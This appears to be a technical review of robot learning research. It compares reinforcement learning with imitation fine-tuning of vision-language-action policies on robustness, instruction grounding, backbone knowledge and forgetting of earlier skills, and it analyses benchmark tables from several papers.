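OpenVLA acts only on the current image. If the object jumps at the fifth step, the next image shows the arm in an unusual position relative to the object, as it would after an unusual start. This may be why imitation does about equally badly on both tests. Planner demonstrations should contain few such images, whereas an RL policy produces them whenever it misses.

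Liu and colleagues plotted the movements from both kinds of training. The RL trajectories covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles, while the imitation trajectories stayed close to the planner's paths. They think this wider coverage is the main reason for the execution results. The narrower coverage of the imitation trajectories would also explain why imitation stopped improving at 16,000 trajectories, if further trajectories mostly repeated the same kinds of path.

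If so, the label "out-of-distribution" overstates how new the unseen robot pose is to the RL policy. No training episode began in that pose, but the arm may have passed through a similar one during a clumsy attempt. Mistakes in training could not have exposed either policy to the five new tables.

Example videos from Liu and colleagues fit this account. After the object moves, the imitation policy continues without holding anything, while the RL policy goes back and completes the task. But the videos show only two selected cases per test, and the RL policy also fails to grasp in many of them.

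The evidence for the coverage explanation is still indirect, because the two policies had different training objectives as well as different training states. One was rewarded for finishing the task, while the other was trained to match a planner. Training an imitator on equally varied states would separate the effect of the states from that of the objective, and experiments that imitate RL-collected data come close to this.

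The planner probably also made imitation look worse than it needs to. People controlling a robot by hand sometimes miss and correct the mistake, so human demonstrations can include recoveries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planner data may lack the variety of human data. Their imitation policy also gets stuck after grasping in many of the videos, including some where only the scenery has changed. Even in-distribution, it grasps the object in 92.2 percent of attempts but succeeds in only 78.1 percent. They had traced getting stuck to idle steps in the planner's demonstrations, and filtering may not have completely solved the problem.

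All these results come from one kind of task in one simulator. Pick-and-place is also fairly forgiving, because a robot that misses a can is usually able to try again. Learning to recover would help less in a task where the first mistake spills or breaks something.

### A re-run with a stronger imitation policy

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated the experiment with the original training code. Their PPO results came within a few points of the original results, but their imitation policy was clearly better than the original one. They trained it on 2,000 demonstrations for 7,500 updates, whereas Liu and colleagues had used 16,000 demonstrations and 60,000 updates. In-distribution success rose from 78 to 82 percent, and average success on the vision tests rose from 64 to 74 percent. The original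 imitation policy may have trained for too long.

They also tried several ways of combining the methods. Scores are in percent, with the share of in-distribution success kept in brackets.

| Policy | In-distribution | Vision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82 | 74 (90) | 46 (56) |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75 | 65 (87) | 67 (89) |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92 | 76 (83) | 82 (89) |
| PPO started from the imitation policy, 1 million steps | 87 | 78 (90) | 51 (59) |
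| PPO guided by the imitation policy, 1 million steps | 93 | 76 (82) | 79 (85) |

Against the better imitation policy, RL's lead on the vision tests shrinks to 2 points, even without correction for in-distribution success. Its lead on the execution tests is still 36 points.

The half-trained PPO policy's results largely resolve the objection about unequal starting scores. The policy scores lower than imitation in-distribution (75 percent compared with 82) and on the vision tests but 21 points higher on the execution tests, so its robustness to disturbed positions can't be a by-product of being better at the task overall.

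The result for the policy that started from imitation is harder to explain. It trained for a million steps in states that its own actions led to, as the ordinary PPO policy did, but reached only 51 percent on the execution tests, so training on its own rollouts was evidently not enough. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the LoRA weights become harder to adapt once they have fitted the demonstrations closely. Another possibility is that a policy that has learned to copy the planner rarely tries the movements it needs to recover. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

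Imitation worked much better as a temporary guide. In the last row of the table, PPO started from the warmed-up model with fresh LoRA weights, and a penalty kept it close to the imitation policy. The penalty, KL(imitation, new), stayed at full strength for 100,000 steps and faded out over the next 200,000, and the remaining steps were pure PPO. This policy nearly matched the execution score of ordinary PPO in half the steps. Adding the usual imitation loss on the demonstrations, with the same schedule, gave a somewhat lower execution score of 74 percent.

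Poyarkov and colleagues ran each configuration with only one or two training seeds, so small differences are unreliable. For example, in-distribution success was 75 percent with no penalty, 68 percent with a weak one, and 93 percent with a stronger one. The large difference in execution between imitation and PPO is much more reliable, since two teams found it with different imitation policies.

### Flow-matching policies

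Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, ran the same kinds of tests on Pi-0 and its successor Pi-0.5. They first trained each whole model, with about 3.3 billion weights, to imitate 16,384 planner episodes. They then froze the vision-language part and used PPO to train the 300 million weights that generate actions. Their training tasks included 17 receptacles instead of a single plate.

They tried both Flow-SDE, with noise on a fixed schedule, and Flow-Noise, which trains a small network to decide how much noise to add and discards that network after training. The table averages the five vision tests and the two execution tests, again with the share kept in brackets. (The published vision average includes reworded instructions, so it differs slightly.)

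| Policy | In-distribution | Vision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0, imitation | 38.4 | 33.7 (88) | 13.2 (35) |
| Pi-0, RL with Flow-SDE | 78.8 | 60.4 (77) | 31.5 (40) |
| Pi-0, RL with Flow-Noise | 77.8 | 64.4 (83) | 24.2 (31) |
| Pi-0.5, imitation | 40.1 | 37.3 (93) | 22.4 (56) |
| Pi-0.5, RL with Flow-SDE | 90.9 | 66.2 (73) | 45.4 (50) |
| Pi-0.5, RL with Flow-Noise | 89.7 | 69.8 (78) | 54.9 (61) |

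RL again improves every success rate, often by a lot. But the share kept on the execution tests rises in two cases and falls in the other two, and neither rise is close to OpenVLA's, from 51 to 84 percent. On the vision tests, the share falls every time. Chen and colleagues think freezing the vision-language part limited how well the policy could adapt to new textures and backgrounds.

They argue that RL improved success by similar proportions inside and outside the training distribution, citing gains of 126.7 and 102.3 percent for Pi-0.5 with Flow-SDE. However, the 102.3 percent figure matches their Flow-Noise result. With Flow-SDE, average out-of-distribution success rose from 26.4 to 49.3 percent, a relative gain of 87 percent, so the two proportions are less similar than the cited figures suggest.

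Several differences from the OpenVLA experiment could explain the weaker result. The detailed scores don't include the unseen robot pose, one of the two tests on which imitation did worst with OpenVLA. The imitation stage was also short, at 1,000 updates, and left both models at around 40 percent in-distribution, so much of what RL added was ordinary skill at the task. Pi-0 also receives the robot's joint positions as input, and Chen and colleagues suspect it overfits to them.

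The policy that RL starts from may matter most. Liu and colleagues began RL after 140 demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues began after more than 16,000 planner episodes. In the re-run with OpenVLA, PPO that started from a full imitation policy kept 59 percent of its success on the execution tests. Pi-0.5 kept 50 or 61 percent. Both results are consistent with heavy imitation beforehand limiting what RL can teach about recovery, but the models and training differ too much for this to be more than a suggestion.

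Chen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from RL in new scenes on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot has to complete five short tasks in a row. They trained Pi-0.5 in three scenes and tested it in a fourth with different textures, lighting and layout. The policy trained by imitation completed all five tasks in 61.3 percent of attempts, and RL in the three training scenes raised this to 79.1 percent. RL in the fourth scene raised it to 87.0 percent, so training in the other three gave about two-thirds of that gain. Because the new scene differs in both appearance and layout, the result doesn't show which kind of robustness improved.

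### PPO compared with GRPO

The choice of RL algorithm also affects recovery. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a paper on a software framework for this kind of training, reports vision and execution scores in ManiSkill for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA scored 82.0 percent on vision and 85.4 percent on execution with PPO, compared with 74.7 and 77.9 percent with GRPO.

The difference was much larger with OpenVLA-OFT. GRPO reached 84.7 percent on vision and 44.7 percent on execution, while PPO reached 92.1 and 73.6 percent. One possible reason is that PPO's critic can credit the particular movement that rescued an attempt, which GRPO often cannot do. The framework's comparison has no matched imitation policy, so it shows how much RL improved the starting models but not whether more imitation would have done as well.

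### A near-tie on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the camera, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the object layout in LIBERO tasks. Its comparison includes OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation, and RIPT-VLA, which adds RL to OpenVLA-OFT. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each of these two succeeded, for every type of change except the instruction.

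| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Camera | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 36.7 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| Background | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Image quality | 76.7 | 73.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 76.5 |

A new starting pose was by far the hardest change for both models, and each kept 38 percent of its original success. This contradicts the OpenVLA result in ManiSkill, where RL made the largest difference on disturbed positions. *ABot-M0* (2026) lists somewhat different scores for the same benchmark, but the two models are again almost level, with 31.9 and 31.2 percent for a new starting pose and 69.6 and 68.4 percent overall.

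RL may have had too few failures to learn from here. RIPT-VLA is only 0.4 points better than OpenVLA-OFT on the unchanged tasks. If a policy succeeds 97.1 percent of the time on every task, 79 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no failure, and a method that compares attempts within a group learns nothing from those groups. The policy also makes few mistakes that it could learn to recover from. In ManiSkill, by contrast, RL began with a policy that still failed often.

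The LIBERO result also makes it less likely that imitation's weakness comes from using a planner's demonstrations. LIBERO's demonstrations come from humans, but OpenVLA-OFT still failed in most attempts from a new starting pose. Human demonstrations may include some recoveries but still cover too few arm positions. Fei and colleagues also found that several models, including RIPT-VLA, performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target object was moved, which suggests that they had partly memorized its position.

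RL did improve LIBERO-Plus scores in *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), but there it trained a 9-billion-parameter planning model that directs a VLA whose weights stay fixed. Imitation raised the system's success from 19.2 to 66.7 percent, and RL then raised it to 72.2 percent. The gain from RL was largest for changed lighting (7.0 points) and smallest for changed object layout (2.2 points), so it doesn't fit the pattern of better recovery with little change in visual robustness. After RL, the planner solved 1,547 test cases that it had failed after imitation alone, but failed 999 that it had previously solved.

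## New objects and new instructions

The seven remaining tests by Liu and colleagues are semantic tests, which change the objects, the receptacles or the wording of the instruction. On average, imitation keeps 69 percent of its in-distribution success rate on these tests and RL keeps 78 percent. RL's advantage is therefore larger than on the vision tests, where the two tied, but smaller than on the execution tests, where the gap was large. Liu and colleagues conclude that RL "substantially improves semantic grounding". But a policy could also score higher on these tests just by handling unfamiliar objects better.

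### Correct grasps and completed tasks

The rate of correct grasps helps to distinguish errors in choosing an object from errors in handling it. Liu and colleagues don't define this rate formally, but their reward refers to grasping "the correct object", so it presumably counts attempts in which the gripper closed on the object named in the instruction. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns show the success rate divided by the rate of correct grasps.

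| Test | Correct grasp, imitation | Correct grasp, RL | Success, imitation | Success, RL | Finished after grasp, imitation | Finished after grasp, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 92.2 | 97.4 | 78.1 | 93.8 | 85 | 96 |
| One unseen object | 81.8 | 87.5 | 45.3 | 71.4 | 55 | 82 |
| Two seen objects | 79.7 | 82.3 | 61.5 | 75.0 | 77 | 91 |
| Two unseen objects | 65.6 | 75.0 | 29.7 | 57.8 | 45 | 77 |
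| Reworded instruction | 88.5 | 96.9 | 67.2 | 89.1 | 76 | 92 |
| Unseen receptacle | 84.4 | 91.1 | 61.5 | 75.0 | 73 | 82 |
| Usual plate beside an unseen receptacle | 88.0 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 81.2 | 76 | 86 |
| Two unseen receptacles | 86.5 | 88.5 | 45.8 | 59.9 | 53 | 68 |

With one unseen object, RL succeeds far more often than imitation, although the two policies grasp the object at similar rates. Imitation keeps 89 percent of its in-distribution grasp rate and RL keeps 90 percent. RL gains most of its lead after the grasp. It succeeds in 71 percent of attempts, but would succeed in about 48 percent if its only advantage were a higher grasp rate.

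Liu and colleagues suggest that the RL policy learned through trial and error to grasp in a way that depends less on the type of object. In one of their videos, the imitation policy keeps trying to grasp an unseen object that it already holds, while the RL policy lifts the object and finishes the task. The RL policy handles the object better, but part of the difference may come from the imitation policy's general tendency to get stuck. Poyarkov and colleagues trained a stronger imitation policy, which narrowed RL's lead on the vision tests and might narrow it on unseen objects too.

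Imitation and RL keep almost the same share of their in-distribution success rate when the receptacle is unseen, 79 percent for imitation and 80 percent for RL.

Reworded instructions, such as "Can you put … on …?", lower imitation's score by 11 points and RL's by 5. Although a policy doesn't need the words when there is only one object on the table, imitation's loss shows that the words still affect its movements and that unfamiliar wording disrupts them. RL's smaller loss is a real gain in robustness, but it is little evidence of whether the policy can tell one request from another.

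RL's advantage on reworded instructions also didn't appear on LIBERO-Plus, where Fei and colleagues rewrote the instructions more elaborately. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 81.5 percent of those trials, and RIPT-VLA, its RL-trained counterpart, in 80.1 percent. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which describes a large policy for many robots and tasks, reports little benefit from RL after extensive imitation. RL in the simulator SimplerEnv raised success on an out-of-distribution version of SimplerEnv by 0.4 percentage points.

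### Choosing between two objects

The two-object tests come closer to measuring language grounding. The simulator picks both objects at random and names one of them, so the image alone isn't enough to determine which one to move. Neither policy was trained on this choice during fine-tuning, when the table held only one object.

Dividing a policy's correct-grasp rate with two objects by its rate with one gives a rough estimate of how often it chooses the correct object. For seen objects, the estimate is 86 percent for imitation and 84 percent for RL. For unseen objects, it is 80 percent for imitation and 86 percent for RL. A policy that chose at random would score about 50 percent. The estimate assumes that the second object doesn't obstruct the gripper, and that a policy that first grasps the wrong object doesn't then grasp the right one.

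Both policies evidently use the object's name. The RL policy may be somewhat better at choosing among unseen objects, but the difference is small given only three training seeds, and it doesn't appear with seen objects. Even with two unseen objects, handling accounts for most of the RL policy's lead in success. The imitation policy's success rate would rise from 29.7 to about 34 percent if it grasped the correct object as often as the RL policy does, and to about 51 percent if it instead finished the task after a grasp as often as the RL policy does.

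Adding a second unseen receptacle lowers imitation's score by 15.7 points and RL's by 15.1, so there is again no sign that RL is better at acting on names.

### How imitation can teach a policy to ignore the instruction

A policy learns to use the instruction only if this improves its predictions of the demonstrator's actions. With $o$ for the image, $l$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action, the largest possible reduction in the average imitation loss from reading the instruction is

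$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, l) = I(a; l \mid o) \le H(l \mid o).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the image is known. If every scene in the data comes with only one instruction, the image determines the instruction and $H(l \mid o)$ is zero. A policy that doesn't use the instruction can then reach the same loss as one that does. If a scene comes with two equally common instructions, using the instruction can reduce the loss, but mainly early in the task, because once the arm is heading for the can, the image shows which object the demonstrator wanted.

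In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to an imbalance in robot data. A demonstration with 200 frames provides 200 pairs of images and actions but only one instruction, so the policy has much more varied data for learning to act from vision than from language. Even with this imbalance, a handful of instructions will matter if the data pair several of them with the same scene.

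*LangForce* (2026) shows that instructions can contribute little to a policy's success. A policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts across 24 RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same type of policy trained with them. On the LIBERO-Object suite, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate was largely unchanged. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rates of the models they tested fell almost to zero. The models still tended to reach for the original object.

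Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this target swap on two VLAs, Pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and on two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. On the simulated LIBERO-Object tasks, the policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. The two VLAs behaved similarly on physical robots. All the requested objects were visible and within reach, and in the simulated tests the policies had seen each of them in training.

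Jiang and colleagues also replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence and counted how often the policies still completed the original task. On LIBERO-Object, the success rate remained between 49 and 87 percent. On LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share the same set of objects, it fell to between 4 and 12 percent. This supports the explanation above, since the policies depended on language much more when the scene alone did not determine the task.

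*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two shortcuts. In a scene shortcut, the arm goes to the same place whatever the instruction. In an instruction shortcut, it goes to where the named object stood during training. OpenVLA-OFT took the scene shortcut, while Pi-0 and Pi-0.5 took the instruction shortcut. The Pi-0.5 finding seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' result for that model, but both could hold if the original target was standing where the requested object used to be. Blocking connections inside Pi-0.5 showed that it did use information about the object's actual location, but that the learned association with the old place overrode it.

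These shortcuts make rewording tests hard to interpret, because a policy can be robust to new wording either because it understands the instruction or because it ignores most of it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that the behavior of Pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed little when an instruction was rephrased in abstract terms or when it named an object that wasn't there.

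The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is to learn the two parts separately:

$$\pi(a \mid o, l) \propto \pi^p(a \mid o)\, L(l \mid o, a).$$

The first factor, trained without language, proposes actions that are possible in the scene. The second scores how well each action fits the instruction. Suppose the first gives a probability of 0.7 to grasping a can and 0.3 to grasping a box. If the instruction is to grasp the box, and the second factor scores the can at 0.1 and the box at 0.9, the final probability of grasping the box is 0.27 / (0.07 + 0.27), or 79 percent. The first factor still affects the result, but the instruction can outweigh it. Xu and colleagues report better generalization to unseen instructions and objects than with existing methods. They use only imitation, so their results don't show how RL would perform.

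### Lost knowledge or a lost answer format

Imitation on robot data can also damage the vision-language model inside the policy. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, on robot demonstrations. They then tested it on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its score fell from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary question-answering data did not prevent a steep decline.

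Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so a model that could no longer recognize objects would still get about half the questions right by guessing. A score of 0.04 percent is therefore too low to be explained by a loss of object recognition. The model may have stopped giving yes-or-no answers at all. Yu and colleagues don't describe how they scored the answers, but if they used the F1 score, which counts correct "yes" answers, a model that always answered "no" would also score zero. In either case, the score doesn't measure how well the model can still recognize objects.

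Results for OpenVLA point to the same problem. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on twelve benchmarks of visual understanding, and it scored zero on ten, including the English version of MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. On the Chinese version it scored 43.0, not far below the 55.7 of the model it was built from. A likely explanation is that English text now triggers robot actions, because OpenVLA's robot training paired English instructions with action tokens, while Chinese text still triggers ordinary answers. It is implausible that the model lost all knowledge of images in one language but not the other.

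The results in ManiSkill fit this too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with RL and with imitation, and both policies usually picked the named object out of two. The link between names and objects had survived well enough for that, although OpenVLA may have learned about some of these objects from its robot data. Because both methods started from OpenVLA, whatever damage robot pretraining had done to the original vision-language model was there before either kind of fine-tuning began.

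A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, avoids the problem of answer format. Jiang and colleagues trained such probes on policies that had chosen the wrong object, and the probes could still identify the requested one accurately. This shows that the policies had processed the object's name, but not that they had connected it to the right object in the image. They also found that a policy's attention could stay on the original object.

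Better question answering doesn't guarantee better control either. *VLM4VLA* (2026) gave vision-language models extra training on questions about spatial relations, pointing and robot scenes before turning them into policies. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the best mixture of extra data produced a policy that only matched the one built from the unmodified model on the CALVIN benchmark.

### Two ways to protect the backbone

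Hancock and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by writing robot actions as ordinary text. Their method, VLM2VLA, represents a movement as a string such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters" instead of a reserved token. They used Gemini, a commercial vision-language model, to divide existing demonstrations into subtasks and describe the motion in each. They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on these descriptions with LoRA. Before fine-tuning, the model already assigned much higher probability to such text than to arbitrary action tokens, so it should need to change less.

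The resulting policy kept over 85 percent of the original model's performance on visual question answering. On a physical robot, VLM2VLA was competitive with OpenVLA on familiar pick-up tasks, though OpenVLA was better. VLM2VLA did better when the task needed knowledge from outside the robot data. For example, when asked for the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character, it succeeded in 60 percent of 30 attempts.

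A control version had the same model, data and LoRA training but used rarely needed tokens for the digits in its actions. It kept its question-answering ability about as well as the text version did, so LoRA was probably the main reason the models didn't forget more. But the control succeeded in only 30 percent of attempts at the Ash Ketchum task. The policy also had to connect the knowledge it retained to actions, and the text format seems to have helped with that.

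VLM2VLA has practical drawbacks. It takes a median of 6.1 seconds to produce one round of actions, controls the gripper's position but not its rotation, and relies on Gemini to check whether each subtask is complete.

TwinBrainVLA runs two copies of a vision-language model. One stays frozen, and the other learns to control the robot while drawing on the frozen copy's internal activations at each layer. With Qwen3-VL, Yu and colleagues raised average success in SimplerEnv from 55.2 percent for a single network to 64.5 percent. Training both copies reduced this to 58.8 percent, so the gain didn't come only from having a larger network.

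On a physical robot, both policies were fine-tuned on red, green and blue blocks and then asked for a yellow one. TwinBrainVLA succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts and the single network in 9. When the instruction was to put all the blocks in a box, TwinBrainVLA succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts and the single network in none. The frozen copy can't forget, but its knowledge can affect the actions only through the part that learns from demonstrations. Both remedies use imitation, which shows that imitation fine-tuning doesn't have to erase what the backbone knew.

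### Whether a success reward restores grounding

When each scene has only one possible task, a reward for success does not by itself favor a policy that uses the instruction over one that ignores it. In Liu and colleagues' training scenes, a policy can earn the full reward by always picking up the only object and putting it on the only plate. RL reinforces whatever actions led to success, including those that came from a shortcut, so the argument about the imitation loss also applies to RL in such scenes.

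When training scenes allow several tasks, a policy needs the instruction to succeed reliably. Suppose a scene contains a can and a box, and the instruction asks for each half the time. A policy that ignores the instruction can succeed at most half the time. RL penalizes going for the wrong object, which demonstrations never do explicitly. Imitation also benefits from such scenes, because the correct action depends on the instruction. The choice of training scenes may matter as much for grounding as the choice between RL and imitation.

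RL would still need some successes to learn from. In the target-swap test on LIBERO-Object, Pi-0.5 completed the requested task in 11.5 percent of attempts. At that rate, 62 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, which is enough for GRPO to make progress. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts, so only about 4 percent of its groups would contain a success. A policy with such a strong shortcut would probably need demonstrations of the alternative task before RL.

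No one appears to have published a target-swap test on matched policies, one fine-tuned by RL and the other by imitation. Jiang and colleagues don't describe any of their four policies as RL-trained. The nearest substitute is the set of two-object tests in ManiSkill, which show that policies could still choose an object by name after RL. However, those scenes had no habitual target for the policy to fall back on.

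There also appears to be no published measurement of a robot policy's vision-language ability before and after RL, with an imitation policy for comparison. The closest evidence comes from *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), which used GRPO to train vision-language models on three games and a navigation task. Success in the box-pushing game Sokoban rose from 13 to 80 percent. In all four environments, the RL-trained models also improved more than imitation-trained ones at answering questions about images. These models don't control a robot arm, and improvement in the training environments doesn't show that broader knowledge survived.

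## What happens to earlier skills

Most of the tests so far varied a single kind of task. To see how fine-tuning affects a policy's other skills, researchers train it on some tasks and test it on different ones. Three teams have compared RL with imitation this way in simulation. In each comparison, policies fine-tuned with RL largely kept their other skills, while those fine-tuned with plain imitation lost many of them. But imitation can also preserve earlier skills if training continues on a small sample of data from the old tasks, and none of the three teams tested that version.

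### Five tasks in a row with RL

Hu and colleagues used GRPO and rank-32 LoRA to train OpenVLA-OFT on five tasks from a LIBERO suite, one after another. On LIBERO-Spatial, the policy made 10,240 attempts at each task before moving to the next. Training never returned to earlier tasks and used no replay or KL penalty. Continual learning researchers usually include this procedure, called sequential fine-tuning, as the baseline they expect to cause the most forgetting.

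They repeated the experiment with Pi-0 on four RoboCasa tasks and with OpenVLA on four ManiSkill tasks. The table shows averages over three seeds, in percent. The last column gives held-out success for a policy trained by RL on all the training tasks at once.

| Policy and benchmark | Trained tasks, base | Trained tasks, final | NBT | Held-out, base | Held-out, final | Held-out, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
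| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 51.5 | 57.1 | 51.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 1.0 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 27.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Long | 83.0 | 89.8 | −2.4 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 85.2 |
| Pi-0, RoboCasa | 18.9 | 29.5 | −0.1 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill | 51.6 | 70.9 | −1.0 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 50.7 |

None of these runs shows meaningful forgetting. The Pi-0 result is the weakest evidence of this, because the policy gained only about 11 points in training and so had less to forget.

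Held-out success rose in every run, but usually by only 3 to 6 percentage points. On LIBERO-Object, the policy succeeded in 93.2 percent of attempts to put the five groceries it had trained on in a basket, but in only 25.4 percent of attempts with the other five. RL preserved the base policy's ability to handle those other objects and improved it slightly, but the policy was still far from handling groceries in general.

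Joint training did slightly better on the trained tasks, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Hu and colleagues doubled the number of attempts at the weakest task in the three settings where this gap was widest, and this largely closed it.

Hu and colleagues also tried six methods designed to reduce forgetting or preserve a pretrained model. Because there was so little forgetting to prevent, most of these mainly slowed learning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached only 66.1 percent on the trained LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Training a separate LoRA adapter for each task reached 79.6 percent. This prevents forgetting but can't improve held-out tasks. Replaying demonstrations of earlier tasks with an added imitation loss reached 80.2 percent, but held-out success fell to 49.2 percent, slightly below the base policy. On LIBERO-Object, the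 same method's held-out success was 26.7 percent, higher than that of plain RL. Hu and colleagues tuned the strength of these methods but did no tuning for sequential fine-tuning, so the comparison didn't favor that simpler procedure.

The result also held under other conditions. When each LIBERO-Spatial task had its own camera position, lighting or robot location, NBT stayed between −0.5 and 0.6, and held-out success changed by −0.6 to +2.4 points. Three other task orders gave an NBT between −0.3 and 1.6, and held-out success rose in all of them. The paper also reports high retention for a policy trained on all 30 tasks from the three LIBERO suites in a row, but shows it only in a graph. This run left no tasks from those suites to hold out.

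### The same sequence with imitation

Hu and colleagues compared RL with imitation only on LIBERO-Spatial. They started from the same base policy and trained it to imitate 432 demonstrations instead of using RL.

| LIBERO-Spatial | RL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks, right after training on each | 81.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained tasks, after all five | 81.2 | 29.9 |
| NBT | 0.3 | 78.7 |
| Held-out tasks (base policy 51.5) | 57.1 | 1.1 |

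The top row, average success right after training, is the final average plus four-fifths of NBT, because NBT covers only the first four of the five tasks. The imitation-learning policy learned each new task better than the RL policy did, but then lost most of what it had learned.

The same figures put the average final success rate on the first four tasks between 12.4 and 21.3 percent. The five final success rates add up to 5 × 29.9 = 149.5, and the fifth task can account for at most 100 of this, so the other four averaged at least 49.5 / 4 = 12.4 percent. These four averaged at most 100 percent right after training and then fell by 78.7 points, so they ended at 21.3 percent at most. The base policy averaged 56.9 percent over all five tasks, so it must have averaged at least 46 percent on these four. Imitation therefore left the policy much worse at these four tasks than it was at the start,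 even though it had been trained on each of them.

Hu and colleagues also measured success on each task just before training on it began. With imitation, success averaged 53.8 points below the base policy's, with no variation across seeds. The simplest explanation is that success had fallen to zero every time. If so, training on a single task was enough to eliminate success on the next task in the sequence.

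In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot must put a black bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position differs. The imitation policy could still do the latest task, so it hadn't forgotten how to grasp a bowl. On earlier tasks, it probably kept reaching for a place it had learned recently. Each training stage has only one instruction, so neither the imitation loss nor the RL reward requires the policy to use that instruction, but RL evidently did much less damage to the base policy's existing link between instructions and movements.

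It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the training settings. The imitation policy trained for 600 steps with batches of 256. Hu and colleagues report no search over learning rates or stopping points for it, and apart from the batch size, it seems to use settings meant for RL. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have preserved more of the earlier skills. Since imitation was 11.5 points ahead of RL right after training on each task, its training could have stopped earlier and still matched RL on the new task. The source of the demonstrations is also unclear. LIBERO supplies 50 per task, or 250 for five tasks, so the 432 demonstrations must either include some from elsewhere or cover more of the suite.

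### Picking up a can and opening drawers

The robot experiment in *RL's Razor* addresses the tuning problem more directly. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA to pick up a can in SimplerEnv, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They placed the can at 100 positions on a grid. For imitation, they collected ten successful attempts from each position by RT-1, an earlier robot policy. For RL, OpenVLA made five attempts from each position in every round and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

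The researchers trained imitation policies with seven learning rates and three batch sizes, and used the same training configurations for RL. For each method, they kept the policies that no other setting beat on both the can and the drawers, then compared these best trade-offs. This avoids comparing a well-tuned method with a badly tuned one, and keeps imitation from looking worse merely because it trained further on the new task.

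Fine-tuning with RL improved the policy's success at picking up the can and left its success with the drawers nearly unchanged, whereas imitation improved success with the can only by reducing success with the drawers. Shenfeld and colleagues plot the robot's success rates but don't give the numbers, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

Opening a drawer requires a different movement from lifting a can, so this experiment tests unrelated skills better than one that holds out another bowl position. But it has only one new task and one demonstrator. According to the KL account, imitation should do less damage when the demonstrations resemble what the policy would already do. RT-1's behavior may differ a lot from OpenVLA's, and Shenfeld and colleagues didn't try other demonstrators on the robot task.

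This experiment also contradicts a claim by Hu and colleagues, who write that no previous work had shown on-policy RL reducing forgetting in VLAs. *RL's Razor* appeared about six months before their paper and reports this effect for OpenVLA. They cite it, but only as evidence about language models. Their own study adds longer sequences, a range of benchmarks and the measurement of NBT.

### Nine tasks trained, one left out

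In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT on nine of the ten tasks in a LIBERO suite and tested it on the remaining one. They did this for three different held-out tasks in each of LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they trained on the nine tasks together, so there was no later training stage in which the policy could forget a trained task.

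Both methods started from the same weak policy. Imitation used 450 further demonstrations, and RL used GRPO on 450 starting scenarios. Both exceeded 90 percent on the trained tasks, but their results differed greatly on the left-out tasks.

- On LIBERO-Goal, imitation dropped to zero on all three left-out tasks as soon as training began. RL improved them by 5 to 15 points.
- On LIBERO-Object, imitation failed on the cream cheese and the salad dressing. RL improved on both, with a gain of 36.5 points for the salad dressing. The two methods were about equally good with the milk, where imitation rose from 57.8 to 74.6 percent and RL gained 16.4 points.
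- On LIBERO-Spatial, imitation lost about 10 points on one left-out bowl position and failed completely on two. RL raised the first from 43.3 to 71.8 percent and gained 7.1 and 13.3 points on the others.

Li and colleagues plotted success on each left-out task against success on the trained tasks throughout training, which shows whether stopping earlier would have helped. On LIBERO-Goal it wouldn't have, because the policy lost the ability to do the left-out tasks almost as soon as training began. A different learning rate might still have changed the curve.

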